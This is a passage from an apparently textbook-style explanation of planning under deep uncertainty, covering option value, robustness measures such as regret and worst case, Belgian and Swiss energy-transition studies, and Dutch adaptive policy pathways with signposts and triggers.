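Waiting for information helps only if it arrives soon enough. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and brings in either 4 or 0, with equal odds. Investing now gains 1 on average. Waiting to learn the payoff and investing only if it is 4 gains 1.5 on average, but later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, waiting is better only if the information comes within about eight years. For climate policy, the 2026 textbook concludes that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better if people learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

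The information must also be good enough to change the decision. Suppose the site owner can wait for a survey that is right 70% of the time. Even after a bad result, preserving the site would be worth 9 on average, compared with 8 for developing it. The owner would preserve it whatever the result, so the survey is worthless. Waiting for it is better than developing now only if the survey is right more than 80% of the time.

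Sometimes the only way to get the information is to act. *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If the owner has to develop some land to find out what the rest is worth, leaving the whole site alone yields only 15, and the best choice may be a trial. If developing a tenth of the site is enough to find this out, and all the values are proportional to area, that tenth yields 1.6 and the rest yields 17.1, for a total of 18.7. Similarly, a country will learn little about how fast it can install offshore wind turbines unless it builds some.

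Keeping an option open also costs money, whether the planner waits or builds. The site owner gives up 8 in period one by waiting, and Belgium would pay about €28 billion for additional early renewables that it might not need. Waiting for the wrong thing can cost more than either. In the British electricity study, a country that held out for a breakthrough that never came paid 61% more.

### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

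All these option values are averages, so they require a probability for each outcome. Kwakkel (2020) argues in *Is real options analysis fit for purpose in supporting climate adaptation planning* that this makes real options analysis unsuitable for adapting to climate change, because probabilities for scenarios many decades away mean very little. Titton (2026) notes in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* that many tipping points are hard to assign a probability to in advance.

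Planners have used the method under these conditions anyway. *A novel illustration of real options analysis* describes two New Zealand cases, a flood plan and a coastal hazards strategy, both looking 100 years ahead. In both, analysts used real options to examine whether measures that the authorities could change later were worth paying for.

The objection is partly right, because without probabilities nobody can say that the option to preserve the site is worth exactly 4. But a rough probability may be enough to make the decision, as with the town's power plant. If $p$ is the chance that the preserved site is worth 30, waiting to learn yields $8 + 22p$ on average, which is more than 16 whenever $p$ is above 36%. If the owner would learn nothing by waiting, the threshold would be 53%.

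Sometimes the owner can choose without knowing the probabilities. If developing the site yielded nothing in period one, waiting to learn would yield either 8 or 30, and developing immediately would yield a certain 8, so waiting would be at least as good in both outcomes. In the model, keeping an option open is never a mistake if the owner gives up nothing by doing so, however unlikely the owner is to use it.

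When waiting has a cost, the owner can compare regrets, meaning how far each choice falls short of the best possible one. Developing now has a regret of 14 if the preserved site is worth 30, and waiting to learn has a regret of 8 if it is worth 0. An owner who wants to minimize the largest regret should therefore wait. If waiting brought no learning, its largest regret would be at least 16, so the same owner should develop now. The irreversibility effect appears even without probabilities. But an owner who cares only about the worst outcome should develop now, with or without learning, because that guarantees 16, while waiting guarantees at most 8.

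## How should early decisions be scored?

The site owner's best choice depended on whether the aim was a small regret or a good worst case. Planners who compare early decisions face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They must rank a few candidates using results from hundreds of scenarios with no agreed probabilities, and the scoring method they use can determine which decision ranks highest.

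### The main measures

Let $c(x,s)$ be the total cost of early decision $x$ in scenario $s$, including everything the planner does later, and let $c^*(s)$ be the cost for a planner with perfect foresight. Let $m(x,s)$ equal 1 if the plan meets every limit in that scenario and 0 if it does not. With $N$ scenarios, the main measures are:

| Measure | Formula | A decision scores well if it |
|---|---|---|
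| Worst case | $\max_s c(x,s)$ | is never very expensive |
| Maximum regret | $\max_s \,[c(x,s) - \min_{x'} c(x',s)]$ | is never much more expensive than another candidate |
| Share of scenarios managed | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_s m(x,s)$ | stays within the limits in many scenarios |
| Cost above the benchmark | $c(x,s) - c^*(s)$ | costs little more than a plan made with perfect foresight |
| Rosenhead's index | $n(S_x)/n(S)$ | leaves many acceptable end states attainable |

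The town that had to choose a power plant before it knew the demand for electricity shows how the first three can disagree:

| Plant | Cost if demand is low | Cost if demand is high | Worst case | Maximum regret | Share with a ceiling of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 50% |
| Large | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 100% |
| Expandable | 5 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 50% |

The large plant has the best worst case. The expandable plant has the lowest maximum regret, because it never costs more than 1 above the cheapest choice. The share of scenarios managed depends on the ceiling. If the town raises the ceiling to 9, the expandable plant succeeds in both scenarios too. If it lowers the ceiling to 5, the large plant fails in both.

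McPhail, Maier and colleagues (*Robustness Metrics*, 2018) trace the worst-case rule to Wald, regret to Savage, and *satisficing* to Simon. Satisficing means looking for a decision that is good enough rather than optimal. They recommend satisficing measures for requirements that must be met, such as a city not running out of water, and suggest regret for planners who worry about paying for infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary.

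Coppitters and colleagues compare each transition's cost with the cost under perfect foresight and no shocks, so their measure, which they call "regret-like", includes damage that no planner could have avoided. Suppose the transition costs 900 without shocks, 1,000 with shocks that the planner foresaw, and 1,050 with the same shocks after an early decision made in ignorance of them. Their measure would be 150, but only the 50 added by the early decision is regret.

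Like the VSS, these cost measures can become infinite when there are hard limits. If each of the five Belgian decisions breaks the carbon limit in at least one scenario, neither the worst case nor the maximum regret can rank them, but a count of scenarios still can.

### Counting the options that remain

Long-range plans often consist of separate investments spread over many years. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, warned that the scheme that looks best today may turn out to be a poor one before it is complete. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta developed this idea in 1972, using the case of a company that had to choose factory sites one after another. Their index measures how much useful choice an early decision leaves. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the robustness of decision $d_i$ as

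$$r(d_i) = \frac{n(S_i)}{n(S)}$$

where $S$ is the set of all end states that perform acceptably, $S_i$ is the set of those that are still attainable after the decision, and $n$ is the number of members. Suppose there are eight acceptable end states. Decision A leaves six of them attainable and decision B leaves three, so A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.375. Both decisions leave the planner inside the viability kernel, which requires only one remaining path. The index also reflects how many acceptable destinations remain.

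In *Robustness in Practice*, Best, Parston and Rosenhead (1986) applied the method to health services in Ontario. They surveyed experts and grouped the answers into several futures. They then looked for sets of initial actions that kept useful options open, accepting any future health system that was good enough.

The score depends on how finely the analyst divides the end states, so the ranking of two decisions can reverse even when neither decision changes. Suppose A rules out two of the eight end states, and B keeps only those two and one of the six that A keeps. If the analyst splits each of the two that A rules out into five variants, with the same power plants on different sites, there are now 16 end states. A's score falls from 6/8 (0.75) to 6/16 (0.375), and B's rises from 3/8 (0.375) to 11/16 (0.69).

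The index also gives full credit for options that nobody will use. For example, a country could keep five types of nuclear reactor available and never build any of them. Counting only end states that perform acceptably excludes the useless ones, but an acceptable end state may still never be chosen because something cheaper is always available. Quasi-option value avoids this problem by accounting for how likely the planner is to want each option, but calculating it requires probabilities. Counting options can also miss a weakness they share. If six end states all rely on imported hydrogen, a single embargo could eliminate all of them.

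Finally, the index does not account for cost, so a decision that scores 0.75 might cost twice as much as one that scores 0.375. *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Decisions*, a comment on the 1972 proposal, therefore describes the index as a supplementary criterion.

### Ranking the five Belgian decisions

The table compares the other four decisions with the myopic baseline, which costs €926 billion without shocks and manages 73% of the scenarios.

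| Decision for 2030 | Cost without shocks | Scenarios managed |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed renewables | €14 billion more | 1 point fewer |
| Nuclear phase-out | €45 billion more | 14 points fewer |
| Hydrogen | €67 billion more | 2 points fewer |
| Accelerated renewables | €28 billion more | 12 points more |

The baseline beats delay, hydrogen and the nuclear phase-out on both cost and robustness. A planner who cares only about these two measures can reject all three without deciding how much robustness is worth. But the baseline's lead over delay in robustness is only about five to eight scenarios, so its lower cost is the better reason to prefer it to delay.

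The remaining choice is between the baseline and accelerated renewables, which costs €28 billion more and reduces the failure rate across the sampled scenarios by 12 percentage points, or about €2.3 billion per point. Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on how bad failure would be and how likely it is. If the real probability of failure also fell by 12 points, the spending would be worthwhile if avoiding failure was worth more than €233 billion, about a quarter of the cost of the whole transition. But the sampled scenarios are very harsh, so the real reduction might be only 3 points. Avoiding failure would then have to be worth about €930 billion, as much as the whole transition costs.

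This calculation probably makes accelerated renewables look worse than they are. Coppitters and colleagues find that the strategy's costs stay closer to those of a planner with perfect foresight as shocks get worse. The €28 billion gap applies when nothing goes wrong, and it may shrink or disappear when both decisions succeed but shocks occur.

### The hidden probabilities in a count of scenarios

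A share of scenarios may seem to avoid probabilities, but it gives every sampled scenario the same weight, $1/N$. If carbon capture is available in half of the sample, a planner who chooses the decision with the highest share is acting as if the chance of carbon capture were 50%. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Early decision | Success with carbon capture | Success without it | Share if half the scenarios have it | Share if 80% have it |
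|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on carbon capture | 80% | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| Prepare to do without it | 60% | 70% | 65% | 62% |

Relying on carbon capture is the better choice if its chance of being available is above 60%. Using equal weights assumes a value for that chance without any discussion of what it should be.

In *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020), Quinn and colleagues tested whether a broad sample of scenarios can be neutral, using water users in Colorado's part of the Upper Colorado River Basin. They based one set of scenarios on the historical record, one on climate projections and one on reconstructions of the more distant past. A fourth set spanned the full range of the other three. The ranking of water users by robustness differed between the sets. Even with a broad, evenly spread sample, someone must choose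 the ranges and decide whether the uncertain factors vary independently.

The DMDU Society's *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) defends equal weights as a starting point. Analysts first use them to find the scenarios that matter, then discuss with the people affected how likely or relevant those scenarios are. This is reasonable only if the analysts publish both each decision's overall percentage and the conditions under which it fails.

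Rankings may also be more reliable than percentages. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2020 study, *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, found that the choice of scenarios strongly affected the options' robustness values but affected their ranking much less. A different sample of scenarios might therefore change Belgium's 73% and 85% considerably and still leave accelerated renewables ahead, although the Colorado results show that this is not guaranteed.

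Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, doubt that any sample can cover the uncertainty of an energy transition. With just 15 independent, normally distributed inputs, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will end up more than two standard deviations from its expected value. They want modellers to look for explanations that people can check without the model. For Belgium, one such explanation is that existing solar panels keep working if the public later turns against new ones, which is a reason to build early that does not depend on the exact figure of 85%.

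### Regret depends on the alternatives

Maximum regret needs no weights, but a decision's score can depend on options that nobody would choose. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, considers this illogical. If the town can build only the small or the large plant, their maximum regrets are 6 and 4, so it should choose the large one. If a neighbouring town then offers to sell it electricity, at a total cost of 1 with low demand and 20 with high demand, the offer has a maximum regret of 12 and the town turns it down. But the offer lowers the lowest possible cost with low demand from 4 to 1, which raises the large plant's maximum regret to 7. The small plant's stays at 6, so the rejected offer changes the town's best choice from the large plant to the small one.

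A perfect-foresight benchmark avoids this problem if it already includes everything the model can build. Adding another candidate then doesn't change the others' scores, although adding a new technology to the model still might.

Regret also depends heavily on extreme scenarios. Zachary proves that if the planner chooses a single quantity and the cost curves are convex, two scenarios are enough to determine the result. Suppose a country must order power plants and may need 50, 52, 54, 56 or 60 GW. Each surplus gigawatt costs 1 and each missing gigawatt costs 3. To minimise its maximum regret, the country should order 57.5 GW, which gives a regret of 7.5 if it needs either 50 or 60 GW. The three scenarios in between make no difference. If an analyst raises the highest scenario from 60 to 64 GW, the best order rises to 60.5 GW. A planner who treated the five scenarios as equally likely and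 minimised average cost would order 56 GW in both cases.

This is a practical problem because in 2016 Great Britain was using this method to decide how much generating capacity to secure several years ahead. Zachary recommends checking carefully whether the two decisive scenarios are reasonable.

A single scenario can determine which option is best under the worst-case rule. Suppose the town adds a scenario in which a shortage of materials raises the cost of the small plant to 30 and that of the large plant to 31. The small plant now has the better worst case, even though it saves only 1 in the new scenario and costs 6 more than the large plant when demand is high.

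*The Scenario Culture* (2019) rejects least worst regret more firmly, arguing that sparing decision-makers discomfort is a poor reason for a decision and that the method makes no distinction between likely and unlikely scenarios. This is mainly an objection to looking only at the maximum. As Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025) show in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, average regret ranks decisions in the same order as average cost:

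$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_s \big[c(x,s)-c^*(s)\big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s c(x,s) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_s c^*(s)$$

The last term is the same for every decision, so it cannot affect the ranking. Average regret does, however, bring back the equal weights.

### How often do the measures disagree?

McPhail and colleagues explain why measures disagree by breaking each one into three choices: how to express the results (as they are, as regret, or as success or failure), which scenarios to use (for example, all of them or only the worst), and how to combine the results into one number. The more two measures differ in these choices, the more likely they are to rank decisions differently. The choice of measure matters less when one option does better than another in nearly every scenario.

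They tested this on water supply in Adelaide, with 72 options and 125 scenarios; the operation of Lake Como in Italy, with 19 policies and 28 scenarios; and flood protection on a hypothetical Dutch river, with 11 plans and 3,000 scenarios. The table shows how often two measures put a pair of options in the same order:

| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Dutch river, damage |
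|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret and average result | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Maximum regret and worst case | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% |
| Maximum regret and peakedness | 11% | 50% | 23% | 40% |

Peakedness measures the shape of the spread of results, not how good they are, so it often gives a very different ranking. In general, the way of combining results mattered most. The worst-case measure in Adelaide was an exception. It could not separate many of the options because they failed to meet demand in every year of the worst scenario.

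The comparison does not include the share of scenarios managed. McPhail and colleagues cite a study by Herman and colleagues that compared two regret measures with two satisficing measures. It found that the choice of measure could significantly change which decision ranked best, though the two regret measures tended to agree.

In *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt applied five robustness measures to European energy policy and recommended using several. They found it especially useful to show the average result and the spread around it separately, because a single score hides how much average performance a planner gives up for a narrower spread.

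### Finding decisions worth scoring

Even a perfect measure can only rank the decisions being tested. Choosing those decisions by hand, as the Belgian researchers did, keeps the test close to real political debates but may leave out better ones.

Coppitters and colleagues suggest finding more candidates with a method called *modelling to generate alternatives*. The modeller first calculates the lowest possible cost, $c_{min}$, and then searches for plans that are as different as possible from the cheapest one but still satisfy

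$$c(x) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,c_{min}$$

Even the hydrogen decision, the most expensive of the five, costs only 7% more than the baseline. That is well within the usual allowance $\varepsilon$ of 10–30%, so there are probably many untested decisions in the same cost range. Kchaou and colleagues found 2035 systems that did better than the cheapest one in this way.

A small allowance can still exclude good hedges. The town's expandable plant costs 25% more than the cheapest plant if demand is low and 12.5% more if demand is high, so a search with a 10% allowance would miss it in both cases.

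Wiest and colleagues instead derive their candidates from a large set of scenarios. They studied how Switzerland should use its limited supply of biomass, such as wood residues and manure, in a net-zero energy system in 2050. They found the cheapest system in each of 1,000 scenarios. Across these systems, biofuel production used anywhere from 0 to 24.8 TWh of biomass a year. They then used a decision tree to sort the systems into five strategies. "Fuel and chemicals", for example, uses at least 11 TWh for biofuel and 4.1 TWh for chemicals.

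The researchers then imposed each strategy on all 1,000 scenarios, let the model choose the rest of the system, and compared the cost with the lowest possible cost in that scenario. They did the same for Switzerland's current use of biomass. The regrets are in millions of Swiss francs a year:

| Strategy | Scenarios in which it is best | Average regret | 90th percentile | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
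| Fuel and chemicals | 26.2% | 39 | 115 | 562 |
| Biomethane | 10.6% | 55 | 96 | 677 |
| Biofuel | 20.9% | 59 | 150 | 702 |
| Chemicals | 26.2% | 65 | 197 | 816 |
| Hydrogen | 11.7% | 186 | 351 | 593 |
| Current use | 0% | 3,206 | 4,215 | 5,310 |

Fuel and chemicals ranks first or joint first on every measure except the 90th percentile. The order of the others depends on the measure. Hydrogen has the second-lowest maximum regret but by far the highest average regret of the five new strategies. Making hydrogen from wood releases the carbon as CO₂, which becomes expensive if there is little permanent storage for it. Wiest and colleagues also map which strategy has the lowest regret under different conditions, so readers who disagree with the equal weights can apply their own judgement.

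They conclude that Switzerland must avoid its current use of biomass, which is mainly for heating and combined heat and power plants. The size of the gap is partly due to how they define the strategies. The five new ones set only minimum or maximum amounts for some uses, while "current use" fixes all eight uses at today's levels and leaves about a third of the available biomass unused. A more flexible version would probably have lower regret. The conclusion still looks sound, because fewer than 2% of the cheapest systems use more than 1 TWh of biomass for low-temperature heat.

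The Swiss study's more serious limitation as a guide to early decisions is that its model designs the 2050 energy system with full knowledge of the scenario, even after the researchers impose a strategy. A planner who had to build the system in stages would adapt less well, so the real regrets are likely to be higher. The candidate strategies also come from separate perfect-foresight runs, which can miss a hedge like the expandable plant.

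A search that optimises the robustness score directly can find such a hedge, because it scores each candidate across all the scenarios at once. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches for a proposed reservoir in northern Australia and for Lake Como. The choice could make a significant difference when the scenarios covered a wide range of conditions, depending on the robustness measure. But direct searches need far more computing power, since testing 10,000 candidates in 1,000 scenarios takes 10 million model runs. They can also give a few extreme scenarios too much influence over the result.

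## How is a plan designed to be changed later?

How well an early decision scores depends on what the planner does afterwards, and in most of the tests so far, a model recalculated those later decisions after each shock. A government can also prepare its later decisions in advance by listing the actions it might need, deciding what would show that it needs them, and making sure today's choices don't rule them out. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a ten-step method for drawing up such a plan and tries it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

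### Tipping points before dates

The planner starts by defining success in measurable terms. For the Rhine delta, success over the next 100 years meant no floods, water shortages no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature. The planner then lists possible actions and works out the conditions under which each would stop meeting these objectives. Those conditions are the action's adaptation tipping point. A sea wall, for example, might be high enough until the sea has risen by 60 cm.

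The planner uses scenarios only at this stage, to estimate when the tipping point will arrive. If the sea rises by 0.5 cm a year, the wall lasts 120 years, and if it rises by 1 cm a year, the wall lasts 60. Haasnoot and colleagues call this timing the action's "sell-by date".

Keeping the condition separate from the date saves work when forecasts change. A new sea-level forecast changes the year the wall becomes too low, but not the 60 cm limit. The Dutch wanted a method that depended less on particular scenarios because a new set of climate scenarios had forced them to update existing plans, according to *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024), a review of 238 papers.

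When one action reaches its tipping point, another has to take over or add to it. The planner draws the workable sequences of actions in the style of a metro map. Each line is an action, each terminal is a tipping point, and transfer stations mark where the planner can switch to another action. People with different priorities will prefer different routes, so the planner looks for first steps that several routes share. Finally, the planner chooses what to do now, prepares for ways the plan could go wrong, and sets up monitoring. A *signpost* is something to watch, such as the sea level, and a *trigger* is the value at which the planner acts.

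### Reading a map of the IJsselmeer

The IJsselmeer is a large lake behind a dam on the Dutch coast. The IJssel, a branch of the Rhine, flows into it, and the lake supplies much of the country with water in dry periods. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that its current management would be good enough for about 30 years, then mapped ten further actions for securing fresh water. The table gives lake levels relative to a fixed reference level.

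| Action | Sufficient until | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the lake level vary more | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
| Send more Rhine water down the IJssel | 2040 | Little or none |
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | Some |
| Lower the lake to −0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | Some |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | Some |
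| Lower the lake to −0.8 m in dry periods | 2100 | Moderate |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Grow crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Change how people use the land | After 2100 | Some |

One route is to use water more efficiently first, then raise the lake level to +0.1 m, and later either raise it further or switch to hardier crops. Haasnoot and colleagues rule out routes that begin with a large action, because the country may never need that action and can still take it later if it does.

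The most important blocked transfer comes from flood protection. The lake drains into the Wadden Sea by gravity, which will stop working if the sea rises and the lake doesn't. The government can raise the lake and its dikes along with the sea, or keep the lake at its present level and install large pumps. The pumps are cheaper and do less harm to nature. But if the government relies on them, it can no longer raise the lake to store more fresh water. That removes three of the ten actions in the table, including one that would last beyond 2100.

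After installing the pumps, the government could still lower the lake in dry periods, but it would first have to pay to adapt water inlets and shipping locks. The 2024 review describes *transfer costs* as a way to include such expenses when comparing routes. Suppose pumps cost 20 and raising the lake costs 30, but raising it after installing the pumps means spending another 15 to rebuild them. Doing both in that order then costs 65 instead of 50, and a planner who priced each action separately would miss the extra 15.

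On a map of this kind, lock-in appears as a line with few or no transfer stations. But the published IJsselmeer map covers only fresh water, so it does not show the pump problem. Haasnoot and colleagues explain the problem in the text and acknowledge that the drawing works best when there is one main objective. A simple remedy would be to draw the fresh-water map twice, with and without the pumps.

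The country doesn't need to raise the lake much before about 2080, but it has to protect the option long before then. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest planning rules that allow people to build outside the dikes only if the buildings can adapt to higher water. When locks and dams need replacing anyway, engineers can design the new ones for a range of lake levels. Meanwhile, the government can let the lake level vary more and encourage the regions to use water efficiently. The researchers compared the preferences of people who favour government control, environmental protection or free markets, and found that all three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step.

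The dates in the table are rough. No fast model of the whole delta existed, so the researchers relied on expert judgement and earlier studies, and assumed that the climate and water demand would change at a constant rate. Newer model results suggested that the map also used a stricter standard than intended, with shortages allowed only about once in 100 years. If the country accepts a shortage every ten years, the current approach may last about 50 years instead of 30.

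### Scenarios that unfold year by year

Droughts and floods often make a government change its plans, but a straight-line projection leaves them out. A *transient scenario* describes conditions year by year, including the good and bad years. A snapshot describes only one future year, such as 2100, and *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation illustrated for water management* (2015) notes that most scenarios for local and regional adaptation are of this kind.

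Suppose a town plans to raise its dikes after the next severe flood, and the work will take ten years. If severe floods come in 2031 and 2075, the higher dikes are ready for the second, but if they come in 2031 and 2036, the town is flooded again before the work is finished. A snapshot of 2100 could be identical in both cases, so it can't show that the plan works in one and fails in the other.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and Walker (2012), in *Designing Adaptive Policy Pathways for Sustainable Water Management under Uncertainty*, used transient scenarios for the Waas, an invented stretch of river based on a branch of the Rhine. They combined three climate scenarios with ten weather sequences each and recorded the year in which each action first missed its target. For shipping at low water, smaller ships and large-scale dredging each worked in all 30 runs. Small-scale dredging failed in some of the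 runs with the most extreme climate change.

The researchers placed each terminal on the map at the median of these years. This is reasonable for comparing routes but not for deciding when to act, because an action with a median of 2060 has already failed by then in about half of the runs. They also found that the dates for some actions varied so much that it was hard to say when to start on the next one. A planner therefore needs a trigger based on current conditions rather than a date.

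Even with a transient scenario, the modeller has to hide later years from the simulated planner to limit its foresight, as in the second stage of the Belgian study.

### How early must a trigger fire?

Large projects take years to prepare and build, so the planner has to decide well before the tipping point. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, call the last safe moment a *decision node* and find it by counting back from the tipping point. Let $h^*$ be the sea-level rise that the wall can withstand, $v$ the yearly rise and $L$ the lead time in years. The planner has to start when the rise so far, $h$, reaches

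$$h = h^* - vL$$

Suppose replacing the 60 cm wall takes 15 years:

| Yearly rise | Start when the sea has risen by | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 52.5 cm | 105 |
| 1 cm | 45 cm | 45 |
| 4 cm | 0 cm | 0 |

A fixed trigger of 52.5 cm would be too late if the sea rose by 1 cm a year, because only seven and a half years would remain. A fixed trigger of 45 cm would be 15 years too early if the sea rose by 0.5 cm a year. The planner does better by watching both the level and the speed, and starting once $h + vL$ reaches 60 cm. In the last row, the required warning is as long as the wall's remaining life, so the planner has to start now instead of waiting for a signal.

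The speed can also change after the planner has measured it. Suppose the sea rises by 0.5 cm a year until it reaches 50 cm and then by 1.5 cm a year. At 50 cm, the trigger has not yet fired, but the wall has less than seven years left. With a buffer of 15 cm, the planner would have started the new wall at 37.5 cm. Even if the speed tripled at that moment, the remaining 22.5 cm would take 15 years, just long enough to build the wall. But if the speed never changed, the planner would have started 30 years earlier than necessary.

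Planners can also shorten the lead time. If design and permits take seven of the 15 years, the planner can finish them early, so that only the eight years of construction remain after the trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues add that a plan should be ready for moments when change is easier. An old lock may be due for replacement, or a dry summer may have convinced voters that the country needs more water storage.

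### False alarms and missed signals

A trigger can fire when nothing has changed, or fail to fire when something has. Both are likely if the signpost is a rare event. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a major flood each year and a 10% chance of a minor one, and that climate change may multiply both by five. The table gives the chance that each possible trigger fires within ten years, counting at most one flood of each kind per year:

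| Trigger | Risk unchanged (false alarm) | Risk five times as high (correct alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| One major flood | 9.6% | 40% |
| Two major floods | 0.4% | 9% |
| Four minor floods | 1.3% | 83% |

Waiting for a second major flood almost eliminates false alarms, but it also misses most real changes. Counting minor floods works much better because there are more of them, but only if they become more common for the same reason as major ones. If the town's drains were blocked, minor floods could increase while the danger from the sea stayed the same.

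The Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water, uses similar reasoning. Dutch storm-surge barriers close when the water is high, and more frequent closures would be a sign of rising seas. But alarms warning of a possible closure are more common than closures, so they are likely to reveal a change earlier. Global average sea level should also give an earlier signal than measurements on the Dutch coast, where year-to-year variation hides more of the trend.

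Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that measure causes, such as sea level, from those that measure results, such as flood damage, and recommend using a mix. Causes tend to give earlier and clearer signals. Results depend on many other things, including how many houses people have built, but they convince politicians more because they relate directly to the objectives.

They also used simulated weather to estimate when trends in the Netherlands would become detectable under strong warming, at a 5% significance level. In half of the simulated series, the trend in the summer rainfall shortage became detectable between about 2025 and 2035. For average summer river flow, the range was about 2035 to 2045. A trend in sea level would probably be detectable by 2035. On the 2013 map, the current approach to fresh water fails in the early 2040s, so a planner who watched only river flow might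 learn of the problem too late to build anything.

A planner who can't wait that long can accept weaker evidence. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest treating a significance level below 5% as a strong signal, 5–15% as moderate and up to 25% as weak. A weak signal may be enough to justify research or design work, since little would be lost if it were a false alarm. They would normally want strong evidence for large structures. But if a flood defence takes 20 or 30 years to build and being late would be disastrous, they accept that the government may have to act on a weak signal or none. Sudden changes are especially hard to plan for in this way because they give little warning.

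### What should planners watch?

*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes four criteria: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. The last two conflict, because a complete set of signposts covers everything that could make the plan fail, while a parsimonious one is short enough for people to use. The Delta Programme dealt with this by separating the signposts that decision-makers need from extra ones that help analysts understand the first group.

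Complete monitoring covers the plan's assumptions as well as the climate. The Delta Programme assumes that the Rhine can bring at most 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the Netherlands, because any higher flow would flood parts of Germany first. If Germany built higher dikes, more of that water could reach the Dutch border even with no change in rainfall, so the programme also monitors developments upstream. For water demand, Haasnoot and colleagues suggest monitoring farmland area and crop types, which change slowly and are easy to measure.

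Somebody also has to act on the signal. The Delta Programme appointed a group of ten experts to look for signs that the plan needs to change. As of 2018, it had defined its signals as detectable trends rather than specific values, which leaves room for argument about what to do when a trend appears. Only 18 of the 238 papers in the 2024 review by Haasnoot and colleagues identified indicators to monitor, and 13 set values that would trigger an action, usually so that a computer model could generate pathways.

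### When the objective changes too

A tipping point depends on the objective. Accepting a water shortage every ten years instead of every 100 gave the IJsselmeer plan about 20 more years. People's priorities and the institutions that set the targets can change over a century. According to the 2024 review, Wise and colleagues argued in 2014 that pathways should account for how values, knowledge and institutions influence one another, instead of treating the objectives as fixed.

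One way to design a plan that can be changed later is to draw its map of routes for several targets from the start. A route that works under both a strict and a loose target is safer than one that works only under the loose target. The review also recommends setting signposts for changes in values, such as how much flood risk people will accept, and leaving room to switch routes if the objectives change.

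Being able to change a plan's targets can hide a failure. One of the Delta Programme's long-term options is to accept saltier water, which would force some farmers to change their crops or how they use their land. This may be sensible, but it changes the target instead of meeting it. If a government can loosen the target whenever a tipping point approaches, the trigger for action may never be reached. Recording the original target alongside the new one would at least let people see whether the water system or the target has changed.

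### Searching for whole pathways

When there are many possible actions, nobody can draw every route by hand. With 20 actions, there are 6,840 possible sequences of three different actions, even before the planner chooses any triggers. Testing each sequence in 150 scenarios would take over a million model runs.

*Pathway optimisation* searches for good sequences of actions without testing them all. The computer starts with a varied group of plans, each with several actions and triggers for moving from one to the next. It simulates every plan in the same set of scenarios, keeps the better ones, and combines or slightly alters them to make new plans, repeating the process many times. If there are several objectives, such as low cost and few casualties, the result is a set of plans in which none is better than another on every objective.

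In a version for the Waas, the simulated planner reviews the situation every five years. If a flood of a certain size has occurred since the last review, the planner moves to the next action. The plan is nonanticipative because the planner knows about past floods but not future ones, and the sequence of actions and the triggers are the same in every scenario. If the computer could choose a different sequence for each scenario, the calculation would again assume perfect foresight.

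Some scores can put flexible plans at a disadvantage. Suppose a fixed plan costs 10 in every scenario, while a flexible one costs 4 in most scenarios and 10 in the rest. The flexible plan never costs more, but its cost varies, so a score that penalises variation heavily enough would favour the fixed plan. Modellers can avoid this by penalising only high costs.

### Searching for a rule

A pathway specifies a fixed order of actions. *Direct policy search* looks instead for a rule that turns observations into decisions, so the planner can take different actions in different scenarios. The modeller chooses the form of the rule, $\pi_\theta$, and the computer searches for the numbers $\theta$ that make it work best:

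$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} c(\pi_\theta, s), \qquad u_t = \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is what the planner has observed by year $t$, $u_t$ is the resulting decision, and $c(\pi_\theta,s)$ is the total cost of following the rule in scenario $s$. The formula minimises the average cost, but the modeller can instead minimise the worst-case cost or maximise the share of scenarios the rule handles successfully.

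For the sea wall, the rule could be to start building when $h + vL$ comes within $b$ centimetres of the wall's limit. The computer then only has to find the buffer $b$, perhaps by trying 0, 5, 10 and 15 cm in every scenario. No buffer is needed if the sea keeps rising slowly, while 15 cm protects against a tripling of the speed. But the computer has to choose one value for all the scenarios, because the simulated planner knows only how far and how fast the sea has risen so far.

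More complicated rules can combine many observations, for example through a neural network. They may perform better in the simulations, but a minister would find it harder to explain why the rule requires a new wall this year. After any of these searches, the analyst should also test the resulting rule on scenarios the computer did not use, because a rule can fit chance features of one set of floods and droughts.

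### Working backwards from the end

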